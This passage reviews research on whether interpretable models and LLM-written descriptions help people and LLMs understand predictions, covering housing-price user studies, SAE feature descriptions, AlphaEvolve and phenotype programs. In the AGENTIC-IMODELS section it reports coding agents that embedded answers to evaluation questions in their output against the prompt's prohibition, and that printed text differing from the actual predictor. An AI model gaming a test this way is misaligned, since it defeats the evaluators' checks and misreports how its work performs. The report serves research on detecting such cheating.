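Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behavior had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

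As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow their model any more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its weights. They would have done better to follow it, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The model also added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, a mistake that its weights could have revealed. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it predicted $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they also made larger errors than people who had the model but couldn't see its weights, and people who had no model made the smallest errors.

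The same pattern appeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. In a third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to take in. A bank could similarly ask loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and flag unusual files.

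In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. A loan model with ten predicates is closer to that condition than to the two-feature one, and a LeaPR chess model with 50,000 lines of feature code is far larger than the models in either condition.

People's reported confidence in a model did not reliably predict how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model without them, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, there was no clear difference even in confidence.

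A newer study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), is somewhat more encouraging, although it isn't a direct replication. People predicted demand for rental bikes with a transparent or an opaque model. Their mean error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the opaque one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall error also doesn't show whether people catch a particular mistake.

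*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a setup better suited to this question. Its bike-rental model is explainable by design, but the researchers trained it on only part of the data so that it would make systematic errors often enough for people to notice them in a short online survey. Comparing this model with one trained on all the data shows where those errors are largest.

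### Twenty-four AI experts and twelve features

Boggust and colleagues tested how well people understand descriptions written by an LLM. They recruited 24 people from their own organisation who work with LLMs and gave each one descriptions of six SAE features from GPT-2, three written as semantic regexes and three as free text. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't.

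The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. If the phrases activate a feature at 2, 9 and 6 and the near miss activates it at 1, the score is 8. A phrase unrelated to the description, used in place of a near miss, would also have a low activation, so a high score doesn't prove that the participant knew exactly where the boundary was.

On 9 of the 12 features in the study, people scored at least as well with the regex as with the free-text description. One feature responds to variants of "expected to", and its free-text description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, leaves out that distracting detail. Free text worked better for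 a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences. The regex led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

These results are suggestive at best. Only about six people saw each feature in each format, and Boggust and colleagues report no significance test. If the two formats were equally good and never tied, the regex would do better on at least nine of twelve features about 7 percent of the time. The free text also came from the wordier of the two methods in their earlier comparison, so some of the regex's advantage may come from brevity rather than the formal language.

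Boggust and colleagues also chose only features for which both descriptions were accurate, so their study measures how well people understand a correct description but not whether they notice a wrong one. They intended the study to provide qualitative insight and suggest larger studies to measure the benefit.

### Clinicians, scientists and credit officers

There is little evidence from the specialists whom many of these methods are meant to help. Butler and colleagues didn't test their predicates with credit officers, and Huynh and colleagues didn't test their trees with biologists. The radiologist in the CHiLL project used the features to check a prediction, but she had written the questions herself.

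In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for surprises in a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. GPT-4 found that the predicted risk falls at very high levels of creatinine, although high levels usually indicate worse health. It suggested that the data might contain too few patients with such levels, or that doctors might treat these patients more aggressively. A single clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful.

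The main experiments in that paper tested the LLM as a reader. Bordt and colleagues took generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and gave GPT-4 the curves as text. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, while GPT-3.5 read only 3. To check that GPT-4 wasn't repeating facts from its training data, they swapped the values for men and women in a model of who survived the *Titanic*. GPT-4 then reported that being male improved the chances of survival and called this counterintuitive, so it had used the text it was given.

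### LLMs in place of human readers

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, uses an LLM reader to guide the design of new models. A coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) repeatedly rewrites a Python class that fits a regression model to a table and prints the fitted model as text. The agent tries to improve both accuracy on 65 data sets and the share of questions about fitted models that GPT-4o answers correctly from the printed text alone.

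For example, a fitted model might print

y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 questions, used 43 during the search and held back 157 for the final test. A question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, for which the right answer is 5.97. Others are about which feature matters most, how the prediction changes with an input, or what input would produce a given prediction. GPT-4o failed a question of the last kind for a formula like this one, although the formula contains everything needed to answer it.

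In nine runs, the agents produced 467 models. Singh and colleagues ranked these and 16 existing models by accuracy on each data set, then converted the average ranks to a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, the most accurate existing model, had a rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 17 percent of the held-back questions about it. The existing models that GPT-4o could read most easily had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. Among these, it did best on ordinary linear regression, answering 69 percent of the questions correctly. HingeEBM, one of the new models, had a rank of 0.19, and GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions about it correctly. Models from one run also offered better combinations of accuracy and readability than the existing ones on 16 new data sets.

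Some of the agents designed models whose printed text included answers to the 43 questions used in the search, although the prompt forbade this. Singh and colleagues detected the cheating because these models scored much lower on the 157 held-back questions.

The held-back questions are less useful for detecting a mismatch between the printed text and the model. In eight of the ten high-performing models that Singh and colleagues examined, the agents had optimised the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, predicts with lines that bend at certain values, but prints a single slope for each feature. The text is therefore a simpler imitation of the model, and Rudin objects to explanations added later for the same reason. The questions allow small numerical errors, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the text is right for every input.

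Singh and colleagues tested no human readers, and they acknowledge that it's unclear how well their score reflects readability for people. The scores were similar when GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions instead of GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. But agreement among LLMs is weak evidence of readability for people, who may struggle with eight weights that an LLM can apply easily.

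The new models helped other LLM agents analyze data. Singh and colleagues gave four agents a package of ten evolved models for 13 data-analysis tasks and had GPT-4o compare their work with analyses by human experts. The agents' average scores rose by between 8 and 73 percent. Pointing the agents to existing packages with the same emphasis changed three agents' scores by less than 4 percent, so the gain came mostly from the models rather than the prompt's wording. However, GPT-4o had also served as the reader during most of the search, so an independent human judge would make the result more convincing.

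### A scheduling rule at Google

Other evidence comes from people's reports of using LLM-written programs or descriptions in their own work. These reports show that a use is possible, but they seldom include failures, so they can't show how often similar attempts succeed. People who report a success have usually built the tool themselves, as Anthropic had when it audited Claude Opus 4.6.

In Google's AlphaEvolve, LLMs propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. One program it produced is a scheduling rule for Borg, which assigns work to the machines in Google's data centres. The rule deals with what VentureBeat describes as stranded resources, such as spare processor capacity on a machine that has run out of memory.

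According to Google DeepMind (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. The readers here are the company's engineers, who put the rule into operation. Google DeepMind says one practical advantage of the code is that people can read and debug it.

The recovered capacity is evidence that the rule works, but not that reading it made a difference. VentureBeat reports that Google had a simulator based on past workloads, so it could also test the rule without relying on a reader. A bank can test a model that predicts defaults on old loans, but it must wait years to find out whether new ones are repaid.

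### Definitions of a medical condition

A computable phenotype is a program that identifies patients with a given condition from their health records. Experts usually spend a lot of time writing and refining one. Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025), in *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, had LLMs write phenotypes for several forms of high blood pressure, including one that persists despite treatment with several drugs. After each attempt, for at most ten rounds, the LLM received the program's scores, up to ten patients the program had wrongly flagged, and up to ten it had missed.

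For the treatment-resistant form, they tested the best programs on 300 new patients whose charts a physician had reviewed. They measured AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. GPT-4o's final program scored 0.85 after an optimiser had tuned its numbers. An earlier readable model scored 0.80 and a random forest 0.90, with overlapping margins of error. The program had 59 components, compared with 5,539 in the forest. Tuning raised this program's score from 0.79, but lowered the score of another program, written from a less detailed prompt, from 0.86 to 0.74.

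Aldeia and colleagues read the final program themselves and argue that its instructions are clear enough for clinical practice. They noticed, for example, that it roughly halves the score of patients who were both diagnosed with low potassium and prescribed potassium supplements. They suspect this reflects how the patients in the training data were selected.

They also describe the tuned numbers as close to GPT-4o's originals, but one of them changed sign. GPT-4o had added 0.1 to the score of patients with more than five high blood pressure readings while taking two drugs, but the tuned program subtracts 0.16. A doctor might well question a rule that treats resistant hypertension as less likely when there are more high readings, although the rule overlaps with others in the program and can't be judged entirely on its own. Readers can easily find the reversal in the code, but only if they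 check every line.

Aldeia and colleagues used the size of a program as a rough measure of its readability and did not test how well other clinicians understood the programs. They left use in patient care to future work.

### Programs as hypotheses about behavior

Cognitive scientists often express a theory of how people or animals learn as a short program with a few adjustable numbers. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write such programs with an adapted version of FunSearch, the method on which F2 is also based. They used data from three species performing a classic reward-learning task. They report that the programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models for each species, and they read the programs as hypotheses about how the learning works.

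A hypothesis that predicts choices well may still describe the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to model how people and LLMs play repeated rock-paper-scissors, therefore treats its programs as candidate explanations. It examines the simplest programs that fit the data well instead of the ones that fit best.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that LLM-based methods often favour accuracy over plausible structure and identifiable parameters. A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Suppose a program multiplies a learning rate by a sensitivity to rewards and uses the two numbers nowhere else. If the data imply a product of 0.6, a learning rate of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 3 fit exactly as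 well as 0.3 and 2. The data therefore don't support interpreting a learning rate of 0.2 as slow learning.

The DisCo system rejects models with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters. On three behavioral tasks, its models predicted about as well as models designed for each task. Without these safeguards, the models tended to violate known constraints on behavior and were less consistently related to other measures of cognition.

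### Descriptions tested in new brain scans

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, went further than checking a description against existing data. They used their descriptions to design new brain scans. Like HypotheSAEs, their method first fits a numerical model and then puts the result into words:

1. Three people listen to 20 hours of stories in a scanner. For each voxel, a tiny block of the brain, a linear regression learns to predict activity from an LLM's activations on the same stories.
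2. A program finds the words and short phrases for which the regression predicts the strongest response. An LLM summarises them in a description such as "food preparation".
3. An LLM writes new stories in which each paragraph focuses on one voxel's description. The same people read these stories in the scanner.

If a description is right, its voxel should be more active during the matching paragraph than during the others. This happened for 41 of the 51 voxels tested. If the descriptions were useless, about half would pass by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. Antonello and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable increase was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels.

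The instructions for the stories also contained some of the words and phrases from step 2, so the paragraphs carried more information than the short descriptions. But other voxels with the same descriptions became more active too, by 0.14 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.19 for the original targets. This suggests that the descriptions themselves captured part of what the voxels respond to.

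The researchers were the main readers of the descriptions, which they used to look for differences between brain regions. Three regions are known to respond to places, and the first descriptions did not distinguish them. In new stories, location names selectively activated one region and unappetizing foods another, but stories based on the third region's description still activated all three.

Antonello and colleagues also report how often the method failed. In a search for small specialised areas at the front of the brain, 47 of 73 candidates responded significantly to their descriptions in one person, but only 21 of 128 did in another. The method failed more often for voxels where two regressions built from different LLMs disagreed. Researchers can calculate this disagreement before paying for a new scan.

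A successful test doesn't show that a description is the only correct one, because paragraphs on related subjects often activated the same voxels. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that the brain has an area for birthdays and think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. Stories about weddings and reunions could help decide between the two descriptions.
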